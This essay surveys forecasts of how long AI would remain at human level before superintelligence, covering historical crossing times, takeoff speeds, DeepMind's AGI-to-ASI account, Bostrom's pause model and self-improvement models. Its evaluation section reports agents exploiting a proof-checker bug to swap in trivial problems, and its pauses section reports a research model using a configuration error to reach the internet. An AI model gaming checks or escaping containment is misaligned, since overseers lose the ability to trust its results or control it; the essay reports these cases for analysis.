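In medicine, by contrast, human experts are easier to find than beginners. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* observes that researchers often test programs only against experts, which leaves the lower end of the human range unmeasured. One such task is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* finds that programs started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it.

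Even that may overstate the programs' progress. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven programs on the same images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. Ten years is a long time for the last small step to expert level compared with olympiad mathematics, although programs in both fields started with considerable skill.

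### When a human still helps the machine

The human-level stage in chess can also be measured as the period when a machine can beat every human but still lose to a human helped by a machine. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* calls this the centaur phase and says it ends when the machine alone is best. One estimate dates the phase from Deep Blue's win in 1997 to about 2014, or 17 years. Starting from Rybka's rating in 2006 shortens it to eight years. The end date is also uncertain, because a human partner's contribution can shrink for years before it reaches zero.

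Towards the end, according to the economist Tyler Cowen, the human mostly chose between programs that recommended different moves. Groups of programs now make that choice better too.

This phase matters if superintelligence has to beat a large group of experts, who would presumably be allowed to use software. By that standard, chess programs took about 57 years to go from beginner to superintelligent (1957 to 2014), rather than 49.

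### From single fields to general ability

In most of these fields, AI did not pass through the human range in "a few moments". In 2025, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the time between AI that looks like a village idiot and AI that looks like Einstein. He added that the delay then amounted to less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the lower level only with OpenAI's models of 2024. Five years would be very fast compared with chess, but it would leave much more time to react than Bostrom expected when he compared AI to a train that would rush through "Humanville station" without stopping.

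Even if the crossing times are all correct, they don't directly show how long a human-level stage of AGI would last. Suppose general intelligence consisted of only the five fields in the first table. Programs had reached the lower level in all five by 2012, when image recognition reached it, and were at or near the top in all five by 2018, when AlphaStar beat a professional player. The strict human-level stage would have lasted six years, although the five crossings took 28 years on average. Most of the time that AI spent in the human range in chess, draughts and Go had passed before that stage began.

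No single program could do all five, which is another reason for caution. Each earlier crossing came from specialists working on one problem, often with little money. A language model can improve at mathematics, programming and translation in the same training run, so its crossings may be faster and closer together. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times are less informative if progress starts to happen differently, for instance through AI improving itself.

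The fields studied are also a biased sample, because most are games, which are easy to score and practise. AI may take much longer to cross the human range in abilities that are hard to test. Abilities in single fields might not even combine into one general level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is not one unified capacity, and that AI can, in the same field, show superhuman insight and make errors that few people would make. If so, the fields still show how widely crossing times vary, from a few years to half a century, but they give no typical value to apply to AGI.

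### How rare sudden jumps are

Steady progress through the human range could still end in a sudden jump if one invention put AI far ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity and measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Chess programs historically gained an average of 43 Elo points a year, so one that beat its predecessor's rating by 430 points would be a ten-year discontinuity. The largest jump in chess that AI Impacts identifies, in 2007, equaled slightly more than five years of progress.

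AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare in any technology, with only around five verified when it was written. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that even AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, was not such a jump, though there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

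People who expect a jump in ability near AGI often appeal to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms and have fairly similar brains, but only humans went to the Moon. A small improvement in the brain seems to have produced an enormous gain in ability, so a small improvement in an AI might do the same.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than for skills like engineering, and by that standard early humans were not obviously far ahead of other apes. AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so if they built something with a chimpanzee-sized brain, it would probably be a slightly worse engineer than a human. Much of the human advantage may also come from language, which lets people pool discoveries, and language models already learn from that pool. Yudkowsky answers that AI has advantages that evolution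 lacked, since developers can run more of it, whereas nobody can join two brains together. This is a good reason to expect fast progress but a weaker reason to expect a jump, because developers can add computers a few at a time and usually do.

Another argument is that AI could surpass people at many jobs suddenly because its abilities are uneven. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace human drivers, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become much safer when the cars arrive. The first AGI might similarly bring superhuman skill to many jobs at once. AI Impacts objects that new technology rarely replaces people all at once. A car can warn its human driver about bicycles years before it can drive itself, and AI was helping mathematicians long before anyone could call it an AGI.

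AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a jump convincing but considers the question open. That seems about right for capabilities, since the data so far show some fast stretches, like AlphaGo's last six months, but few leaps large enough to take AI across the whole human range.

### Christiano's test in economic doublings

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that progress would be continuous but still extremely fast. He reasoned that somebody will have very powerful AI before anybody has incredibly powerful AI, because a slightly worse version of a valuable machine is usually easier to build and already worth having. The weaker AI might raise economic growth to 50% a year, for example, and the stronger one to 100%. He expected the stronger AI to arrive years after the weaker one, not months or decades.

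If world output grows by 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 110% in six successive years, it rises from 100 to 221 in the first four years and doesn't double within a single year until the sixth. The takeoff is then slow by Christiano's test. If output instead grows by 3% a year for five years and by 110% in the sixth, no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

Calling the first case "slow" is misleading. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by around 3% a year and takes over 20 years to double.

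By this measure, no takeoff had begun by late 2026. Christiano did not claim that one would have, but his view would look wrong if superintelligence arrived within a few years and growth stayed ordinary until then. The results of the forecasts that can already be checked are mixed. Christiano expected large investment and revenue before AGI, and AI companies now have both. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave AI better odds than Christiano did of reaching olympiad gold by 2025, and won their bet.

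A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense doesn't imply a long human-level stage. AI that is excellent at some jobs and useless at others could double the economy over four years without meeting a strict definition of AGI. The first system to meet that definition might then become superintelligent within months.

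## Google DeepMind's account of the way from AGI to superintelligence

Earlier crossings of the human range give no typical time for AGI, so one can instead ask what would carry AI beyond human level and what could hold it back. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked both questions in *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and since revised. They doubt that AI would stop near human level, but they don't estimate how long it would take to become superintelligent.

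### The start line and the end line

Genewein and colleagues place AGI where AI reaches the median human's level on most cognitive tasks, which is the level called Competent in the 2023 framework. They count a system as superintelligent only if it can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in a tenth of the time or less. It must be able to do this in virtually every field.

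The experts can use only the technology of 2010. If they could use anything they invented, they could in theory spend the ten years building a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, so no machine would ever beat them. Fixing the date also keeps the standard from rising as people get better tools.

A stricter endpoint would be the point where a system does as well alone as with help from a large group of people, like the end of the centaur phase in chess, when human partners stopped improving a program's play. Genewein and colleagues decided against this because the bar could be much higher and because it wrongly suggests that people would have no role left, when somebody would still have to decide which results are worth having.

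A machine that equalled human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between the two lines. Google DeepMind regards such a machine as a form of superintelligence, but it would not yet have crossed the line the company sets for the end of the human-level stage.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Software has several advantages over brains. A language model can take in several books in seconds and hold far more in its working memory than a person can. With more computing power, it can think faster or follow many lines of thought at once. It can move to a better computer. Its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned, and each copy can share what it learns with the others.

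These advantages grow as computers improve, and nothing about them changes when AI matches the median human. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI would stall at exactly that level only if several obstacles proved insurmountable. They think it more likely, though with low confidence, that AI will either stall before AGI or continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence.

This is a good argument that AI won't stop permanently at human level, but a weaker argument that the human-level stage will be short. Today's models already have most of these advantages and are still bad at some things that most people find easy. Reading a thousand manuals in a minute doesn't help much if a model can't learn from doing the job. Fast communication may also have a drawback. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, argues that people form deep concepts partly because they can exchange so little information,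 and that machines may not need to form them.

### Effective compute and copies of one AGI

Effective compute is the available computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold a year:

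1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10

If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would be 10 billion times as large after ten years. A developer that could run one copy of an AGI at the start could by then run more copies than there are people.

This result is very sensitive to the inputs. One study they cite puts the improvement in algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise the yearly rate to 22.5 and make the ten-year total more than 3,000 times as large as theirs.

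The growth in spending is the most doubtful of the three. At 2.5-fold a year, spending would rise about 9,500-fold in ten years. Starting from $100 billion a year, the world's spending on AI hardware would reach about $950 trillion a year, several times its current yearly output. The tenfold rate might last a few years, but it could last ten only if AI made the economy grow enormously.

In a more cautious estimate that leaves out any growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues find that better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a given AI at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Copies would still become cheap, but later than under the less cautious estimate. However, newer systems may need much more computation than older ones, and developers may use their extra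 capacity for research instead of running copies.

### How much the group bar adds

Genewein and colleagues don't calculate how much longer the stage lasts if superintelligence has to beat a group of experts and not just the best individual, but these growth rates give a rough idea. A group of 20,000, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, does 200,000 years of work in ten years. An AI that has just reached the level of the best expert in every field could do as much in one year if its developer ran 200,000 copies, each working at human speed.

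| Copies the developer can run when AI matches the best experts | Extra years if capacity grows tenfold a year | Extra years if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 200,000 or more | 0 | 0 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since developers already run very many copies of their models. But the first system at this level might need so much computing power that its developer could run only a few hundred copies. Meeting the group bar would then add several years.

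The table assumes that people and machines can divide the work perfectly, which is rarely true. Suppose a project needs 100,000 years of work, five of which must be done one step after another. The 20,000 experts need ten years in total, five for those steps and about five for the rest. Copies that think at human speed need at least five years, however many there are. If 20,000 copies think ten times as fast, they finish in one year and just meet the standard.

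Faster thinking doesn't help if the five years are spent waiting for an experiment, such as a trial of whether a drug prevents a disease that develops slowly. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that experiments take real time unless somebody can simulate them accurately. On a strict reading, no machine could beat the experts tenfold at such problems, so where superintelligence begins depends on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

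### Scaling, new methods and groups of AGIs

Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from AGI to superintelligence: recursive self-improvement, scaling, new methods and groups of AGIs. AI could follow these paths at the same time.

Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. So far, performance has improved fairly predictably with scale, provided the data grow with the model. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, outperformed larger models trained on too little data. More computing power also lets a system search more possible answers, but blind search fails on nearly all real problems, and even chess engines examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Giving today's models more time to reason also stops helping fairly soon. Scaling would therefore probably not turn a single AGI into a superintelligence unless the methods also improved.

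New methods include additions to current ones, such as letting a model keep learning after its release, and more radical changes, such as chips that work more like neurons. Nobody can forecast the radical changes. Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that current methods aren't enough for AGI, so many of the additions may arrive before the human-level stage begins. If the first AGI can keep learning after its release and share what it learns with every copy, it might improve quickly from the start.

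Even if no single AGI became more intelligent, a group of AGIs might solve problems that none of them could solve alone. A research institute can do this too, but a group of AGIs might do it with less bureaucracy. An AGI that ran a company could talk to every employee at once, so it would need fewer layers of managers.

However, human groups also benefit from members who know different things. A thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge and may all make the same mistake. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial. Nobody yet knows how much an AI group improves as it grows, or on which tasks. This is a large gap in the account, because it defines superintelligence by comparison with a human group.

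### Data, money and the limits of neural networks

Genewein and colleagues list obstacles that would slow AI progress between AGI and superintelligence together with obstacles that would hold it up before AGI. Only the first kind would lengthen the human-level stage, while the second would delay its start.

Running out of data could slow progress or stop it. Models need more text each year than people write, and developers may exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. A better method is to use extra computation to improve the output first. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, used a neural network to propose moves and a search to find better ones, then trained the network on the result. Simulations and conversations with users can also supply data. The data shortage therefore looks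 more likely to slow progress than to stop it, at least in fields where somebody can tell good output from bad.

Money and energy are a more serious constraint on scaling. Developers need ever more chips, electricity and suitable sites, and chips in a large data centre can sit idle much of the time until data arrives from other chips. Revenue from AI could pay for some of the expansion, and more efficient software would reduce how much expansion is needed. Money would matter less if progress came mainly from new methods.

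The limits of neural networks are more likely to delay AGI than to prolong the stage between AGI and superintelligence. Models still state falsehoods confidently, follow malicious instructions hidden in text, and make poor decisions when they have learned to act only by observing others. These problems are all less severe in newer models, which is some reason to expect further gradual improvement. If one of them turned out to be fundamental, reaching AGI might require a different kind of system.

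### The abstraction barrier

Co-author Alexander Lerchner hypothesizes that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. This obstacle, the abstraction barrier, would apply mainly after AGI. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with scientific knowledge only from before Isaac Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis has suggested a similar test, in which an AI would get only the information Einstein had.

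The thought experiment is a weaker objection to AGI than to superintelligence. No individual went from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either, and the median adult has never discovered a law of physics. But large groups of experts do sometimes form new concepts, so a superintelligence would have to as well. Claude's part in the claimed Riemann proof doesn't settle whether AI can do this, because the proof builds on a method from 1969.

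Genewein and colleagues reply that groups of AGIs could become far more capable even if the barrier kept each member near human level. This seems too optimistic, because if no single copy can form a new concept, it isn't clear why 20,000 copies could. If the group can't either, it would do worse than human experts on problems that require a new concept.

A more convincing answer is to let AI learn from raw observations and its own experiments. This might remove the barrier, but progress would then depend partly on how fast experiments run, so the human-level stage could last much longer than one would expect from the growth of computing power.

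### Evaluation beyond human level

To improve a system, developers must be able to tell whether a new version is better. This gets harder during the human-level stage, because people can no longer supply the right answers. A system may also learn to exploit flaws in a test instead of improving at the task.

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

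Agents like these might help people notice bad results if developers gave them a way to report and punish cheating. AI can also write new tests, and systems can compete against each other, as chess programs too strong for any human already do. Scientific progress would be a broader test, but its results come slowly. None of these methods yet measures general ability above human level, so this obstacle is more likely than most to lengthen the human-level stage.

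### Pauses near AGI

Governments or developers could also deliberately slow AI development, for instance after an accident or a public backlash. Commercial and military competition discourages this, since whoever stops may fall behind.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, less than a month after stopping. The pause was meant to improve containment, so it is weak evidence that a developer would stop for longer just because AGI was close.

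Whether a longer pause would be worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make AI and what people would lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the two for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching now is better than never launching when:

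(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting can be better than either choice, because safety research lowers the risk. But on these assumptions about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best time to wait is:

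t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. An initial risk of 20% gives these results:

| Reduction in risk per year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
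|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1 year 3 months | 1.0% |

If research barely reduces the risk, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents, but a short wait is enough if research reduces the risk very quickly.

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore tends to favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A one-year pause would triple the length of a six-month human-level stage but add only a tenth to a ten-year one.

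A leading developer could pause alone until a rival caught up, but Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months. Governments could enforce a longer pause, but with greater risks. Research might move to military projects or less cooperative countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI might also advance more abruptly afterwards.

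The biggest omission from this case for short pauses is future generations, whom Bostrom leaves for later work. He notes that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely and one counts everyone who might live in the future.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a normal technology and that AGI would not be a milestone. As Genewein and colleagues summarize this view, AGI might have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies could adapt without great disruption.

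One reply is that AI could transform work even if its best abilities stopped improving. As running costs fell, the mental work that today's AI can do would become a cheap, standard product, much as machines made many physical goods cheap. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialisation. But low costs don't guarantee fast adoption. A hospital, for example, would still have to test the system, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Interest rates also reacted little to GPT-6 Astra, which fits the normal-technology view better than an imminent economic transformation.

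However, this disagreement is mostly about AI's effects on society, while the human-level stage depends on what AI can do. Slow adoption would lengthen the stage mainly by leaving developers with less money for research and computers.

The two groups are closer than they seem on whether AGI is a milestone. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and think that AI might bring a series of large changes, with no single break when AGI arrives. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how large and fast those changes could be. The comparison of AI with smartphones is weakest on this point, because AI already does some of the work of improving AI, and smartphones didn't design better smartphones.

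## Models of AI speeding up its own research

Besides Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance, estimating how many months or years a takeoff would last requires knowing how much research effort grows as AI improves, and how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Economists have equations for both, and several groups have recently applied them to recursive self-improvement.

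Most of these models cover only software. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that developers can use better software in the next round of research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to develop and manufacture.

### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025) begin *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a toy example. One AGI uses all the available computers and writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made its software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AGIs. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AGIs need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down. But if those two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months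 and about 1.1 months, so progress is speeding up.

Research gets harder in both versions. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling leaves twice as many AGIs to write them.

The general model is:

A = I^r

The software level, A, is how much mental work AI can do on a fixed set of computers. I is the total research effort so far. The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times A doubles when I doubles. Once AI does all the research, I grows at a rate proportional to A. In Bostrom's terms, the AI supplies the optimisation power, and r determines how recalcitrance changes.

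For A to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

In the toy example, r is about 0.6 when progress slows down and 1.7 when it speeds up. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. That value would be an unlikely coincidence, though Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might keep progress close to this steady pace by restricting research whenever progress sped up and relaxing the rules whenever it slowed.

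With a first doubling of four months, the model gives these times:

| r | Each doubling takes | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 16 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 1 | equally long | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3.3 years | 18 years | 366 years |

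At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months. That can't happen, so the model must fail at some point before then.

### How many doublings the stage contains

Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. Ten doublings would turn 200 copies of an expert-level AI into about 200,000, which might meet Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence. But the human-level stage may start at the level of the median human, and it is unclear how many doublings lead from there to the best expert. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

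The number of doublings matters much less if r is high. At r = 2, the last ten of twenty doublings take less than two weeks in total, compared with more than three centuries at r = 0.7.

The model also starts when AI can do all AI research, which might be before it meets a strict definition of AGI. If superintelligence is ten doublings away at that point and AGI arrives after six, only four remain for the human-level stage. Those four take less than six weeks at r = 2, 16 months at r = 1 and 13 years at r = 0.7. If progress is speeding up, reaching AGI later would therefore make the stage much shorter.

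All these times depend on the length of the first doubling, which could be much shorter than four months because AI would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten.

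This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts, though running the AI would cost less as the software improved.

They suggest that a doubling might soon take only a month or two. If the first takes one month, all the times in the table fall to a quarter. Even at r = 0.7, AI would then go through five doublings in ten months, a 32-fold improvement. Eth and Davidson think AI systems may already improve by roughly that much in a year, counting gains from hardware and higher spending. If superintelligence were only five doublings away, the human-level stage could be short even though progress slowed throughout.

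### Estimates of r

One can estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. In one broad study of algorithms, the typical efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r would be around 4. Eth and Davidson don't trust this figure much, because the number of people with computer science degrees is a poor measure of the research done on a particular algorithm.

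The other estimates they collected come from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from less data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |

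Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but its r could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their overall estimate to a range of about 1 to 4 because these figures leave out some improvements, such as better fine-tuning and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers with a fixed supply of computers would probably make slower progress.

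At r = 0.5, ten doublings would take 341 years, compared with 13 months at r = 2. This range is too wide to be much help in estimating how long the human-level stage would last. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion from software alone is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

They also expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits, and eventually to reach zero. But they see no reason for those limits to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans are probably just the first animals clever enough to do science, and greater intelligence is probably possible. Developers also use far more computation to train an AI than a person's brain is thought to use by adulthood, so training could probably become much more efficient. This is a good argument that some doublings remain, but we can't use it to estimate how many.

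In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says good estimates for the most advanced AI are particularly difficult to obtain.

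Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. In their version of the model, r = λ/β, where λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

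The weak point is the λ value of 1.40. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although Chan and colleagues write that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so whether r would stay above 1 matters more than the value of λ.

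### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known reason for doubt comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. The paper showed that fields such as computer chips, agriculture and drug development need more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. If AI research is similar, the number of AI researchers might have to keep growing just to keep progress from slowing.

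But r already accounts for research getting harder. Davidson estimated in earlier work that the cost of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, or about five times for recent AI chips. Chip research therefore has an r far above 1, even though it has become much harder. Chip progress never accelerated explosively because better chips didn't produce more chip designers, whereas better AI software does provide more AI researchers.

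The hardware figures are probably too high for this purpose, as Davidson acknowledges they might be. They are also based on spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In the software model, only the number of researchers grows, so r should be lower. Bloom's results are therefore weak evidence against an explosion, but chips are also fairly weak evidence for one.

### Computers for experiments

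AI researchers usually need to train a model to find out whether an idea works. All the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may overstate researchers' contribution to progress that was partly due to more computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train a model with a lot of computation but fairly small ones when they use little. Without bigger computers, researchers might not have noticed how good it was.

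Whitfill and Wu examined this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on such models. Whether this helps depends on which experiments are useful. If a developer can run 100 experiments a month, each with 1% of the computation of its largest training run, doubling its software's efficiency lets it run 200 experiments on models as capable as before. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses 1% of the computation of the largest run, and that run still uses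 as much computation as before, the developer can still run only 100.

The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict what will work on a large scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But it is harder to tell whether a new method will overtake a known one than to predict how the known one will improve with more computation, and small tests of new methods can be misleading, as the transformer shows.

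AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They might find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop unpromising experiments early, or concentrate on better prompts and harnesses, which take little computation to test. This would help, but nobody has measured how much. The shortage of computers is probably the most serious objection to a fast transition through software alone, and the data can't yet show whether the objection is correct.

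Training also takes time, and the longest runs can last three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model.

### Ord's case that acceleration would be temporary

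In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) bases his main argument on the fact that training runs can't keep getting shorter forever. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Equations like the ones above leave out this delay. They treat progress as continuous, as if every small improvement instantly helped to find the next.

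The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how growth could become infinite. If AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, the faster AI can double it again in one year, then in half a year, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the time per generation to shrink to zero. If every generation takes at least a week, there can be only 52 in a year, and because each brings a finite improvement, however large, AI can't improve infinitely within a year.

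Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research and generations got shorter. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady rate and eventually level off as AI approached the limits of its hardware, methods or data. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect obstacles to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a precedent. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade.

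Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but a human-level stage ends after a finite number of doublings. To see how much difference a minimum generation time makes, take the case of r = 2 again and let each generation double the software:

| Shortest possible generation | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 13 months | 14 months |
| One month | 16 months | 26 months |
| Three months | 31 months | 61 months |

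A minimum of one month hardly changes the time the first ten doublings take. A minimum of three months, about the length of a long training run today, more than doubles that time, but the total is still under three years. The argument therefore makes a very short stage less likely without making a long one likely. Ord agrees that progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

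Ord has another objection, which matters more for how long a human-level stage would last. These models measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, AI might remain weak in fields where no program can score the results. It could then keep improving its own software very quickly and still fall short of superintelligence. Ord acknowledges that the models may also underestimate progress, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful than making it more efficient.

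In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he still finds one credible. Much depends on whether AI can advance through many small adjustments or needs rare new ideas. The summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* adds that AI systems had not shown they could choose the right experiments, recognise important conceptual problems or invent new designs. The claimed Riemann proof has since provided some evidence that AI can contribute important ideas, but Claude's human partner chose the problem and the starting point.

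Ord also told Wiblin that a new superintelligence would be like a brilliant graduate. It might be the best candidate for any entry-level job but not be ready to run Apple, because it would lack relationships and experience of the company. He guessed that reaching a senior level could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of the system could shorten this by pooling what they learn, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. The human-level stage would include this delay if superintelligence means outperforming experienced people at their jobs, but it could end years earlier if superintelligence means being able to learn those jobs faster than anyone else.

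### Measurements of 2026

AI already helps with AI research, but that alone does not create a feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026) examines when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding people and computers. Chan and colleagues, who cite this analysis, write that the productivity gains from AI have not reached that point, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

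Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI's role in its own research. The share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and the 26% is based on ratings by its own models.

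The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster it gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so the speedup depends heavily on the last few tasks that only people can do. Writing code is only part of research, so AI writing 80% of the code doesn't imply that research goes five times as fast.

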